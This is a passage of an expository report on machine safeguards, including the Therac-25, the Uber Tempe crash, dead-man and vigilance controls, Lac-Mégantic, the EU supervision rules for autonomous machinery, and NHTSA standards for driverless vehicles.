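The final correction plan, in July 1987, restored the hardware protection. It included a circuit to shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and a sensor that let operators see the turntable's position. The beam could no longer come on with the turntable in the mirror position or between positions. AECL also added a foot switch that the operator had to hold down while certain parts of the machine moved.

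Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on software alone. AECL lacked a procedure for following up reports of injuries, and it kept assuming it had found the whole cause. Hardware interlocks could have prevented deaths even with those failings in place.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental automated driving system, which was designed to do all the driving on mapped routes. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

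Uber had removed or weakened three layers of protection that might have prevented the collision or made it less severe, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

**Volvo's emergency braking.** The car came with systems that warn of a collision and brake automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. They worked when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's system took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them.

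When Uber's self-driving system detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently. During that second, the system verified the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

After the second had passed, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

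Uber's self-driving test cars used to carry two operators, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. A new tablet had made the notes simpler, and with one operator per car the company could run more cars. Fortune (2019) contrasts this with companies such as General Motors' Cruise, which used two operators.

This left much of the protection dependent on one person's attention. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. In the eleven months to February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved in the crash. That operator was streaming a television show on a phone that evening and looked down for 34% of the time the car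 was moving.

The car's records allow a detailed reconstruction. Lidar, mentioned below, measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed in km/h | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 71 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects Herzberg; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system expects to stay still |
| 4.2 | 72 | The system classifies the object as a vehicle |
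| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 72 | The system classifies the object as a bicycle, and soon expects it to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | The object is partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 | Steering around it is no longer possible; the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | 69 | The operator looks up |
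| 0.2 | 65 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | The operator starts to steer |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system detected Herzberg early but did not recognise that she was crossing. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also did not allow for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross, although Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians and the operators encountered them routinely.

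### How much each layer could have helped

Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. Its own system would have issued a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three it hit her at less than 16 kilometres per hour.

Volvo has an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the situation on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably before hitting it. The two tests are good evidence that the factory system would have reduced the harm, but they don't show that it would certainly have prevented the collision.

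A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that Uber's limits on braking made more difference than the one-second delay. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. The system could decelerate at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second. The table compares four ways of braking from that moment, ignoring the time brakes take to respond.

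| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Immediate braking within Uber's limits | 56 km/h |
| Same maximum, but building up four times as fast | 37 km/h |
| Immediate full braking by the car, as measured by police | The car just stops in time |

Removing only the delay would have reduced the speed by about 7 kilometres per hour. The delay did more harm in combination with the braking limits and the decision not to brake hard when a collision was unavoidable. Recognising Herzberg's path a few seconds earlier would have made the most difference.

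An attentive operator could also have prevented the crash. The streetlights were bright enough, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it lists include Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. NTSB does not mention the absence of Volvo's automatic braking in this formal statement, but concludes in a separate finding that switching it off without replacing its full capabilities removed a layer of protection and increased the risk.

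Uber had reduced its technical protection while relying more heavily on a single operator. People are poor at watching automation that rarely fails, and a second safeguard is meant to work when the first fails. The formal wording could therefore mislead readers into thinking that a more disciplined operator was the main remedy.

### What Uber restored

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour (40 km/h). Volvo's warning and braking systems now stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority. The two technical obstacles were therefore real, but the companies solved them within nine months.

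Each car again carried two people. A camera sounded a chime if the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds, and alerted a supervisor. The driving system kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also braked hard when braking could reduce the force of an impact but not prevent it.

In Uber's simulation of the crash with newer software, the car recognised Herzberg at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation is weaker evidence than the track test of Volvo's system, because Uber ran it itself and already knew which situation the software had to handle.

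### A faulty gate at a robot cell

Michigan State University investigated a death in which a safeguard was present but did not work. A robot moved parts from a press to a conveyor. A worker entered its cell to clean the sensors that signalled when a part was ready, without locking out the robot or bringing its handheld control.

The cell's trapped-key gate was supposed to open only after someone switched the robot to manual mode by removing a key from its control panel. But the system was faulty, so the gate could open while the key was still in the panel. The gate itself had no interlock switch.

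Even a working key system would not have been enough, because the worker entered beside the control panel, where there was no barrier. Removing the key would also have left the power on, since it only changed the robot's mode. The only protection left was the worker remembering to lock out the robot.

In another fatal accident, Michigan State University found that the cell did have automatic protection. Opening the gate should have triggered two light curtains and shut down the robots. The worker apparently entered through that gate without putting a personal lock on its key, and the robot started while the worker was kneeling inside.

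### Comparing the decisions

The cases differ in who took the safeguard away and whether anyone actually decided to do so.

| Safeguard | Why it was missing | What people relied on instead | What else it would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware interlocks on the Therac-25 | AECL considered computer control sufficient | Software that also controlled the machine | Errors in that software |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | Uber's system and the operator | A pedestrian whom Uber's system misclassified |
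| Second operator in Uber's cars | A simpler tablet, and more cars on the road | One operator | A colleague's inattention |
| Working gate protection at the first Michigan cell | A fault and gaps in the design; no documented decision | The worker's use of lockout | A worker who forgot or skipped lockout |

People are most likely to overlook the last column. Uber described the second operator's job as taking notes, which a tablet could make easier. That description left out that a second person in the car can also see the road and makes it harder for the driver to watch television.

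The Therac-25 and the Uber car also lacked independent safeguards. AECL used one computer to position the turntable and to check its position, so a software error could affect both. Uber's system had to recognise a hazard before it could brake for it. Volvo's system used separate sensors and software, and could have reacted when Uber's failed to identify what was ahead.

### When removing a safeguard can be sound

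Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. This is a sensible default, but an absolute rule would prevent companies from replacing an old safeguard with a better one. The accidents also fit the narrower rule that a company may remove a safeguard once it has shown that the replacement covers the same faults.

For the Therac-25, this would have meant finding out what the older machine's circuits had been stopping. AECL could have asked hospitals why fuses blew, repeated those editing mistakes on the new machine and left the hardware interlocks in place during the tests. If the software had allowed a dangerous beam, the interlocks would have stopped it and the engineers would have learned about the error.

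After the accidents, AECL hired a consultant to inspect the most critical software. The consultant found no faulty path through the code for spreading the beam and selecting its energy, but could not be confident that none existed, so AECL added independent interlocks for both functions. AECL considered the code for three other functions, including shutting off the beam, straightforward and added no further hardware interlocks for them.

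Leveson and Turner doubt that any part of such complex software is straightforward. If they are right, inspection was not enough evidence even for the functions that passed. Their objection shows how hard it is for software to meet the narrower rule, since a fault may appear only with a particular sequence of keys or on one pass in 256.

Uber's removal of its one-second delay is a better example. The delay was a safeguard, since sudden braking for a hazard that doesn't exist can cause a rear-end collision. Uber shortened the delay in stages, checked the effect, and then removed it. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. This result supports the change at speeds up to 25 miles per hour, the limit for Uber's tests at the time, but is weak evidence for faster roads.

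Keeping every old safeguard also has risks. If Uber had left Volvo's braking on without resolving its conflict with Uber's own system, the car might have braked unpredictably. But a company that cannot run two safeguards together still has to replace the protection it gives up or limit what the machine does. Uber could have tested at lower speeds until the radars were compatible.

The word "redundant" calls for caution because an engineer can use it to mean that a safeguard duplicates another, which is often the reason for having it. The duplicate is unnecessary only if the other safeguard never fails in a way the duplicate would catch. A clinic in Vancouver had added its own interlock to a Therac-25 to check the current of the electron source. AECL called the interlock redundant, but other users disagreed.

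Leveson goes further and rejects probabilities as evidence for software safety. She points to the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or testing. Before the programme began in 1963, the navy lost a submarine every three years on average. In the following 54 years, it lost none that the programme covered. Improvements other than the rules on evidence may have contributed. Still, the programme shows that a large organisation can make safety decisions without estimating how likely a software error is.

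### Why these cases give no accident rate

These four accidents cannot show how often removing a safeguard leads to an accident, because the total number of removals is unknown. Investigators examine a removed interlock because somebody died. If a company removes one and nothing happens, there is usually no investigation and often no public record.

Even the accidents are incompletely recorded. When the overdoses happened, US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries from medical devices. According to a government study cited by Leveson and Turner, the FDA learned of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Physicians at first attributed several of the Therac-25 injuries to other causes, and the hospital in Yakima recognised its first overdose only after a second occurred more than a year later.

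Long periods without harm are also hard to interpret. The clinic in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before Herzberg's death, sometimes with two operators and sometimes with one. Neither figure shows how many dangerous faults occurred but, by luck, did no damage.

To estimate the accident rate after safeguards are removed, companies would have to record every removal, including the uneventful ones, how long each machine then ran, and how often its remaining safeguards were triggered. The German surveys estimate how common bridged and disabled interlocks are, but they do not track whether individual machines later injure someone.

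## Controls that stop a machine when its operator is gone

Uber's test car kept driving while its operator watched a phone because no device in the car reacted when the operator stopped paying attention. Railways had long dealt with a similar problem, drivers who fainted or fell asleep at the controls, by making the train stop unless the driver kept doing something.

These controls have an input that must keep arriving, a limit on how long it may be missing, and an output that follows once that limit passes.

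| Control | Input | Time allowed without it | Output | A known way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enabling device | A hand holding a switch in its middle position | None | The robot stops | Someone tapes the switch in place |
| Dead-man's handle | A hand or foot on a handle or pedal | None, or a few seconds | Power off, brakes on | A weight or the driver's own body holds it |
| Vigilance device | A button press or use of the controls | Often about a minute | An alarm, then the brakes | The driver presses the button by habit |
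| Watchdog timer | A regular signal from a program | Milliseconds to seconds | A restart or shutdown | One routine keeps signalling after the rest has frozen |
| Lost-link response | A radio signal from the operator | Usually seconds | A drone hovers, lands or flies back | The stored route or landing place is no longer safe |

### Why two of three positions stop the robot

Epson's *Enable Switch* describes a switch on a robot's teaching control that lets the robot move only while the worker holds it in the middle position. Releasing the switch, or pushing it in deep to a position labelled "panic", opens an electrical contact and stops the robot. A cut cable also stops the robot, because it can move only when the contact is closed.

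The third position exists partly because of test results. *Operation of enabling switches*, a manual page, quotes the American robot standard's note that tests have shown people may either let go or hold on tighter in an emergency. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* adds that nobody can know in advance which a person will do. If the robot arm has pinned a worker against a fixture, a tighter grip on a two-position switch would keep the arm moving.

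When a hand relaxes from a deep squeeze, it passes through the middle position again, which could restart the robot at a dangerous moment. The contacts in Banner Engineering's *Enabling Device ED1G Series* therefore stay open on the way back, so the worker has to let go completely and press again. A contact can also stick. Universal Robots' *Three Position Enabling Device* describes two input channels that may disagree for no more than one second. This limit allows for contacts that close at slightly different times but reveals a stuck contact.

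IDEC argues that the three-position switch has to be as reliable as a gate interlock, because people use it where the gate interlock is off. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2011 edition of the robot standard explained the switch in an informative annex, while the 2025 edition puts the requirements in its main text. *Robot stopping functions*, part of a robot safety manual, describes a second button that the worker also has to hold during manual operation at full speed.

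A switch that stops the machine when released protects the person holding it. ABB's *Safe use of the Teach Pendant Unit* tells programmers always to take the control into the robot's working space, so that nobody else can take over the robot from outside. In Michigan State University's *Case 135*, a foreman left the control behind when he entered a cell with a faulty gate, and he died when the arm pinned him between the dies of a press. Universal Robots supports one such switch on the teaching control and one external switch, so a third person in the cell has none to release.

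ABB also tells programmers to release the switch whenever the robot doesn't need to move, and never to disable it. Holding the switch half-pressed against its spring for an hour is tiring, which is an obvious reason to tape it in place.

### Handles, buzzers and watchdogs

A train driver holds a dead-man's handle or pedal against a spring, and letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes. However, anything else that presses with a similar force can also keep the train running. In January 2003 a driver had a heart attack near Waterfall, New South Wales. The inquiry found that the weight of the driver's legs had probably held the pedal in its running position. The train took a curve too fast and derailed, killing the driver and six passengers.

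New South Wales later added vigilance devices to its trains, which require the driver to do something new at intervals, so a slumped body cannot keep them satisfied. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, on the Lac-Mégantic derailment, describes the version on Canadian locomotives, called a reset safety control. If the driver neither resets it nor moves the controls within a set interval, it sounds alarms and then brakes the whole train, which is called a penalty brake application. Locomotives built since 1986 must have one of these devices.

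At 100 kilometres per hour, a train covers about 1.7 kilometres in a minute, so if the driver collapses just after pressing the button, the train could travel that far before the first alarm. A shorter interval reduces this distance but makes pressing the button more automatic, and drowsy drivers can press it without really waking up. A button press is therefore weaker evidence of attention than footage from the camera Uber later installed to check where its operators were looking.

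A watchdog timer does the same job for software. A hardware counter counts down from a set time, such as half a second, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program freezes, the counter runs out and the hardware restarts the processor or switches off the machine's outputs.

Programmers can accidentally defeat a watchdog timer by resetting it from a routine that the processor calls on a fixed schedule, because that routine may keep running after the main program has frozen. A better design resets the timer only after every important task has reported that it is still working. Even then, a watchdog catches only programs that stop or run late. The Therac-25's software stayed on schedule while it prepared the wrong beam, so a watchdog would not have triggered.

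When a remotely piloted drone loses its radio link, it waits briefly and then follows a preset plan, such as hovering, landing where it is, or climbing to a set height and returning to its starting point. The operator chooses the plan without knowing where the link will fail. A return height that cleared every roof last month may now send the drone into a crane, and a boat used as the starting point may have moved. The drone can also fail to carry out the plan. In August 2010, a software fault kept a US Navy helicopter drone from making its programmed return after it lost its link, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington.

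### The unattended train at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, a driver working alone parked a freight train for the night at Nantes, Quebec, on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train had five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway planned to send another driver in the morning.

Two sets of brakes held the train. The driver had tightened hand brakes, which are purely mechanical, on seven vehicles. The locomotives also had their own air brakes, whose compressor needed a running engine, so the driver left the lead locomotive running and shut down the other four. A third system, the automatic air brakes on every car, was off.

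The rules required the hand brakes to hold the train by themselves. Drivers were supposed to check this by releasing all the air brakes and seeing whether the train moved. This driver left the locomotive air brakes on during the test, so the test could not show that the hand brakes were too weak.

The lead locomotive had been smoking heavily, but the driver and a traffic controller agreed to leave it until morning. About ten minutes after the driver left by taxi, someone reported a fire. Firefighters cut off the engine's fuel and opened the electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions required. The railway sent a track foreman with no background in operating locomotives to meet them, and nobody started another engine. With the compressor off, air leaked out of the brakes.

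| Braking force in pounds | Hand brakes | Locomotive air brakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the engine stopped | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 |
| About an hour afterwards | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 |
| Needed to hold the train | | | 146,700 |

Just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It ran downhill for 7.2 miles (11.6 km), reached 65 miles per hour (105 km/h) and derailed in the middle of Lac-Mégantic. The oil caught fire and 47 people died.

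The train had a vigilance device, called a reset safety control, that could have prevented this. Cutting the electrical power to such a device usually triggers a penalty brake application. But a previous owner had retrofitted the one on the lead locomotive, and its wiring ran directly to the battery, so it kept its power when the firefighters opened the breakers. The brakes on the cars stayed off. Investigators tested eight of the railway's locomotives and found that five did not brake when the breakers were opened. No rule required locomotives to brake in that situation, so workshops had no duty to check.

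The automatic brakes had a separate trigger, a fall in air pressure. Their valves respond only when pressure drops by about 3 pounds per square inch (psi) a minute, so that normal fluctuations don't set off the brakes. This train was losing about 1 psi a minute, too slowly to trigger them. In a later test, a tank car lost 80 psi over 75 minutes without braking.

Two of the locomotives that the driver had shut down also had a function that restarted them when the brake pressure fell, but shutting them down by hand disabled it. The driver did not know of the railway's instruction to leave such locomotives on.

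The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that a penalty or automatic brake application would probably have held the train until morning. It would not have held indefinitely, because the air brakes on the cars also leak. In two earlier runaways that the board investigated, the air brakes had leaked off after about seven hours and one hour. Hand brakes are the only protection on a parked train that doesn't weaken as air leaks out, and the board calculated that this train needed 18 to 26 of them, while the railway's own minimum was nine.

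Earlier trains had stayed put at Nantes because drivers always left a locomotive running. This hid the faulty brake tests, much as the Therac-20's circuits had hidden its software error. The board could not establish that a second crew member would have changed the outcome. The driver did not do the test properly, so a colleague would probably not have discovered that the train needed more hand brakes. Even the railway's minimum of nine would not have held the train.

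The train's movement would have triggered some available safeguards, whether or not a driver was aboard. An upgraded reset safety control sounds an alarm at half a mile per hour and applies the brakes if nobody responds. Another device clamps an air hose to the rail, and if the train moves, the hose comes off and releases the air. However, the board warns that an emergency brake application is unreliable once brake pipe pressure is below 40 psi. The pressure had already fallen to 32 psi when this train started rolling, so a safeguard triggered by movement might have acted too late.

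Electronically controlled brakes apply themselves when the pressure falls below 50 psi. Judging by the recorded pressures, they would have applied roughly 15 minutes before the train moved. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended in August 2014 that Canadian railways add physical defences against runaways, according to its *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary*.

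### When no operator is planned for

The driver at Nantes was due to be replaced in the morning, but a machine designed to run without an operator has no replacement coming. A vigilance device on such a machine would sound its alarm, get no response and stop the machine permanently. Some coding agents similarly end their process when there is no person to ask. The designer has to remove the trigger or give it an input that doesn't depend on an operator.

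In a robot cell, the closed gate takes over from the enabling device, but a mobile machine has no such gate unless somebody fences its whole route. Designers therefore often replace the operator's hand with a connection to a remote supervisor. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), includes both the old triggers for stopping a machine and the new one, loss of that connection.

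| Type of machine | Condition for moving |
|---|---|
| Self-propelled, with a driver on board | The driver is at the controls |
| Self-propelled, with a driver walking alongside | The driver keeps operating the control |
| On rails underground | The driver remains in control, as shown by an enabling device |
| Remote-controlled | A validation signal keeps arriving within a specified time |
| Autonomous and mobile | The supervisory function is active, where one is relevant |

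A remote-controlled machine must also stop if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, or if it detects a fault in a safety-related part. The regulation doesn't set the time limit for the validation signal. With a half-second limit, a machine moving at 2 metres per second can travel a metre after the link fails before it starts to brake. A much shorter limit might stop the machine at every brief loss of signal.

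The supervisory function of autonomous mobile machinery must remotely give a supervisor complete and accurate information from the machine about where it is and what it is doing, and alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that need intervention. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands must work only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

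The machine's control system must perform its safety functions by itself, even while following a remote supervisor's command, so that people nearby don't depend mainly on the supervisor for protection. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or both.

These conditions are stricter than a simple lost-link rule, but the supervisory function can still be active while the supervisor is asleep or out of the room. The regulation requires alerts, but its section on supervision does not require the supervisor to respond at intervals. Unlike a dead-man's handle, which reacts when the person is missing, this rule reacts to a lost connection. A company that depends on someone watching the screen could close this gap by adding a vigilance device in the control room, though it would have the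 same problem of habitual button presses.

The section also does not specify what a machine should do if supervision fails while it is on a ramp or across an emergency exit. The machine must not operate without the supervisory function, but stopping there may be the wrong response. People can also enter the danger area to fetch a stopped machine, as the near miss with the two mining trucks showed.

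EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* confirms that the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The old directive assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for a machine's movement. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, an amendment in 2026 changes how the regulation fits with the EU's AI Act. The supervision rule covers mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle carrying pallets through a factory. It does not apply to the fixed arm in the robot cell, and most road vehicles, aircraft and trains fall outside the regulation.

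### When stopping is dangerous

A machine's safe state is the condition it should enter after a failure. For a robot arm, this is usually standstill, although a raised arm may also need a brake to keep it from sinking. At Nantes, switching off the engine was the right way to put out the fire, but it also cut off the air that the brakes needed to hold the train.

An aeroplane cannot stop safely in the air, so cutting the engine when a pilot loses consciousness would cause a crash. Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft that US regulators first approved in 2020, instead keeps the aircraft flying until it can land. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself when it detects signs that the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport within range based on factors including weather and runway length, announces the emergency by radio and lands. It shuts down the engine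 only after braking to a halt on the ground.

In December 2025, Autoland landed a twin-engine King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The low pressure had triggered the system, because pilots without oxygen soon pass out. Both pilots had put on their masks and were conscious, but they chose to leave it engaged. The false alarm did little harm because they could have taken back control at any time. A false alarm that shut down the engines in flight would have been far more dangerous.

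## Vehicles without a driver or occupants: which safety rules are dropped, kept or replaced

A truck that breaks down and stops on the shoulder of a highway endangers the traffic behind it. US rules have long relied on the driver to get out and set up reflective triangles, which is impossible when nobody is aboard. A driverless truck also has nobody who needs wipers to see the road, and if it has no seats, there are no occupants for airbags to protect.

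Two US agencies have been reviewing such rules one by one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the standards that new vehicles must meet, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates how trucking companies operate. Both must publish their reasons and consider public comments, so their decisions show in some detail how regulators work out whom a safeguard serves.

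| Requirement | Whom it mainly serves | Without a driver or occupants | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags and other crash protection | People inside | Ends for vehicles designed to carry nobody | In force since September 2022 |
| Windscreen wiping and defrosting | The person driving | Would end for vehicles without manual controls | Proposal of March 2026 |
| Brake pedal | The person driving | Would end for vehicles that nobody can drive | Proposal of June 2026 |
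| Stopping distance | Everyone on the road | Would stay the same | Proposal of June 2026 |
| Warning triangles | Traffic near a stopped truck | Flashing beacons on the cab take their place | Exemption from October 2026 to October 2031 |

### Crash protection for a vehicle without seats

An occupantless vehicle is designed never to carry people, such as a delivery robot that drives on roads. NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains why these vehicles originally had to meet standards written for people. Cars, buses and multipurpose passenger vehicles carry passengers by definition. Only the definition of a truck covers vehicles designed to carry property, so a delivery robot counted as a truck, and many crash protection standards apply to trucks.

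NHTSA considered whether each standard met a safety need in a vehicle with nobody inside. It found that some did not, including those on crash protection, window glass and windscreen mounting, and it excluded occupantless vehicles from those standards. The rule took effect on 26 September 2022.

NHTSA's original proposal applied the standards only to trucks with at least one designated seating position, a legal term that usually excludes the space where a wheelchair is strapped in. A manufacturer might have fitted a driverless truck with wheelchair fastenings and no seats, carried a passenger and avoided the crash protection rules. Comments from disability advocates on another part of the proposal alerted the agency to this gap, and the final wording covers any truck "designed to carry at least one person".

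Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, suggested a blanket exclusion as one way to simplify the rule. NHTSA refused because the exclusion would also have covered standards unrelated to crash protection, and it examined each standard separately to avoid unintended consequences. It still overlooked the standards on windscreen mounting and on objects intruding through the windscreen until commenters pointed them out.

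The 2022 rule adds protection for children in vehicles that carry passengers but have no steering wheel. Front passenger airbags must either switch off when they detect a young child or inflate gently enough not to cause serious injury. The driver's airbag doesn't have to detect children, since a driver is normally an adult. Without a steering wheel, a child might sit in the left front seat too, so NHTSA now treats it as a passenger seat. That seat needs the same airbag protection as the right one and a belt that locks to hold a child seat. NHTSA estimated that manufacturers would still save about $995 per vehicle by leaving out the manual controls.

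The agency had proposed that cars that can drive themselves but still have a steering wheel should not move in automated mode with a child in the driver's seat, because the steering column and airbag could injure the child. It dropped the proposal for the time being, saying that it wanted to know more about the risk and about less drastic solutions. In an ordinary car, the need for a driver keeps children out of that seat. No regulation had to require this, so the safeguard is easy to miss when the car no longer needs a driver.

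### Clean windscreens and clean sensors

NHTSA's *Modernization of FMVSS No. 103 and FMVSS No. 104* (2026) applies similar reasoning to windscreen defrosting, defogging, wiping and washing. Both standards exist because a person needs a clear view to drive safely. The proposal would exempt vehicles with an automated driving system and no manual driving controls, even if they carry passengers. A vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals would have to comply even if people rarely used them.

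A self-driving taxi could have airbags for its passengers but no wipers. NHTSA expects some manufacturers to fit wipers anyway so passengers can see out. It also identifies two needs that remain without a driver.

The automated driving system needs a clear view. If the manufacturer doesn't monitor the sensors and clear away whatever blocks them, the vehicle may have a safety defect. Passengers also need to get out safely, which is harder if they can't see a cyclist coming up beside the door. NHTSA would let the manufacturer either give them a view outside or use the vehicle's sensors to warn them.

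These duties are much less specific than the ones they replace. The same proposal would update the washer test for vehicles that keep their controls. In that test, slightly salty water with a little coarse dust in it dries on the windscreen, and the washers and wipers have five cycles to clear set areas of the glass. The proposal has no comparable test for a muddy camera. A manufacturer can use the washer test to find a weak washer before selling any cars, but NHTSA usually learns of a defect once the vehicles are on the road.

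A standard test would be harder to write for sensors. Drivers' eyes are all in roughly the same place and all need light to come through the glass, but automated vehicles may have cameras, lidar and radar in different positions, and mud that blocks a camera's view may hardly affect a radar. A better test might check whether the vehicle still detects a pedestrian, or pulls over, when some of its sensors are dirty. Until such a test exists, NHTSA's requirements will serve the same purpose as the old rules but be less precise.

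### A brake without a pedal

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* announces a June 2026 proposal to stop requiring hand- or foot-operated brake controls in vehicles designed never to have a human driver. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distance, a requirement that protects whoever is in front of them. NHTSA would find another way to trigger the brakes in the test.

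The braking standard probably has the clearest division of any rule between what is dropped and what is kept, because it already measured the result that matters. But the test covers only whether the vehicle can stop on command. In the Tempe crash, the brakes were strong enough, and Uber's system didn't use them in time. NHTSA says it is separately developing requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real driving situations.

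The pedal also lets a person overrule the automation. This matters little in a vehicle with nobody aboard, but a robotaxi passenger who sees a child run into the road would need another way to stop the vehicle. A stop request that goes through the driving system would not work if that system failed. But a passenger who panics could stop the vehicle on a railway crossing.

NHTSA has also proposed changes to the standards on gear shifting and tyre information labels. It expects that manufacturers may no longer need individual exemptions once it completes all these changes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, obtained an exemption in July 2026 for a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Its passengers sit facing each other, which the 2022 rule does not address because NHTSA wanted more research on the risks. An exemption lets the agency set conditions for one company, whereas a change to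 a standard applies to every manufacturer.

Safety standards never covered some of what a driver provides. For example, a pedestrian about to cross can look at the driver to see whether the driver has noticed them. *Blue-green lights could signal driverless operation under NHTSA proposal* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports on a plan that would allow special lights to identify vehicles driving themselves and would remove more requirements for manual controls. Pedestrians who saw such a light could know not to look for a driver's nod, but the light wouldn't show whether the vehicle had detected anyone.

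### Benefits for people outside

A regulator who considers only a rule's stated purpose can overlook people the rule protects incidentally. Several commenters on the 2022 rule thought NHTSA was about to do this.

California's transportation agency worried that pedestrians and cyclists who hit the windscreen might suffer worse injuries if occupantless vehicles no longer had to meet the glazing standard. It wanted a new standard that would give them comparable protection.

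NHTSA replied that the glazing standard refers only to people in the vehicle. It still looked for an unintended benefit to pedestrians but found no crash data or research that could confirm one. The middle of a windscreen can absorb an impact fairly well once it breaks, but the pillars at its edges are stiff. A separate standard also makes the mounting stiffer by requiring the windscreen to stay in place in a 48 km/h crash. NHTSA concluded that any overall benefit to pedestrians was uncertain.

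The lack of data is limited evidence, because nearly every modern car has glass that meets the standard, leaving few others for comparison. A better argument for NHTSA's decision is that the standard applies only to vehicles with windows, so keeping it would not have protected pedestrians from a delivery robot with a solid front.

The Automotive Safety Council, which represents makers of safety equipment, had a stronger objection. Crash tests meant to protect a vehicle's occupants also encourage manufacturers to build vehicles that crumple and absorb energy, which helps people in the vehicles they collide with. The council accepted that an occupantless vehicle doesn't need airbags, but wanted some other rule to ensure that its structure absorbs energy.

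In a hypothetical head-on collision, an occupied car and a delivery vehicle, each with a mass of 1,500 kilograms and travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, have a combined kinetic energy of about 290 kilojoules. If both crumple equally, each absorbs 145 kilojoules. If the delivery vehicle's front is completely rigid, the car has to absorb all 290, as much as if it had hit a solid wall at 71 kilometres per hour.

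Nuro argued the opposite, that a vehicle without occupant protection can be smaller, lighter and less dangerous to others, because that protection adds weight and rigidity. Its designers can also concentrate on protecting people outside. NHTSA agreed that the rule might encourage designs that are safer for pedestrians, but said it was not relying on this. It rejected the claim that occupantless vehicles would necessarily be small, since the exclusion has no weight limit and the American Trucking Associations had specifically supported it for trucks over 4,536 kilograms. Manufacturers might even accept more risk to other road users to protect their cargo.

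That reply supports the council's concern, yet the final rule sets no requirement on compatibility between vehicles. NHTSA said it had no evidence of harm, because hardly any occupantless vehicles were on the road, and that it would study and monitor them. This reasoning is defensible for a few slow delivery robots but weak for heavy trucks, because the evidence of harm would come from crashes.

Nuro also pointed out that windscreens have a second, much less important use. US rules require the vehicle identification number to be readable through the glass by someone standing next to the left windscreen pillar. NHTSA left this problem for later.

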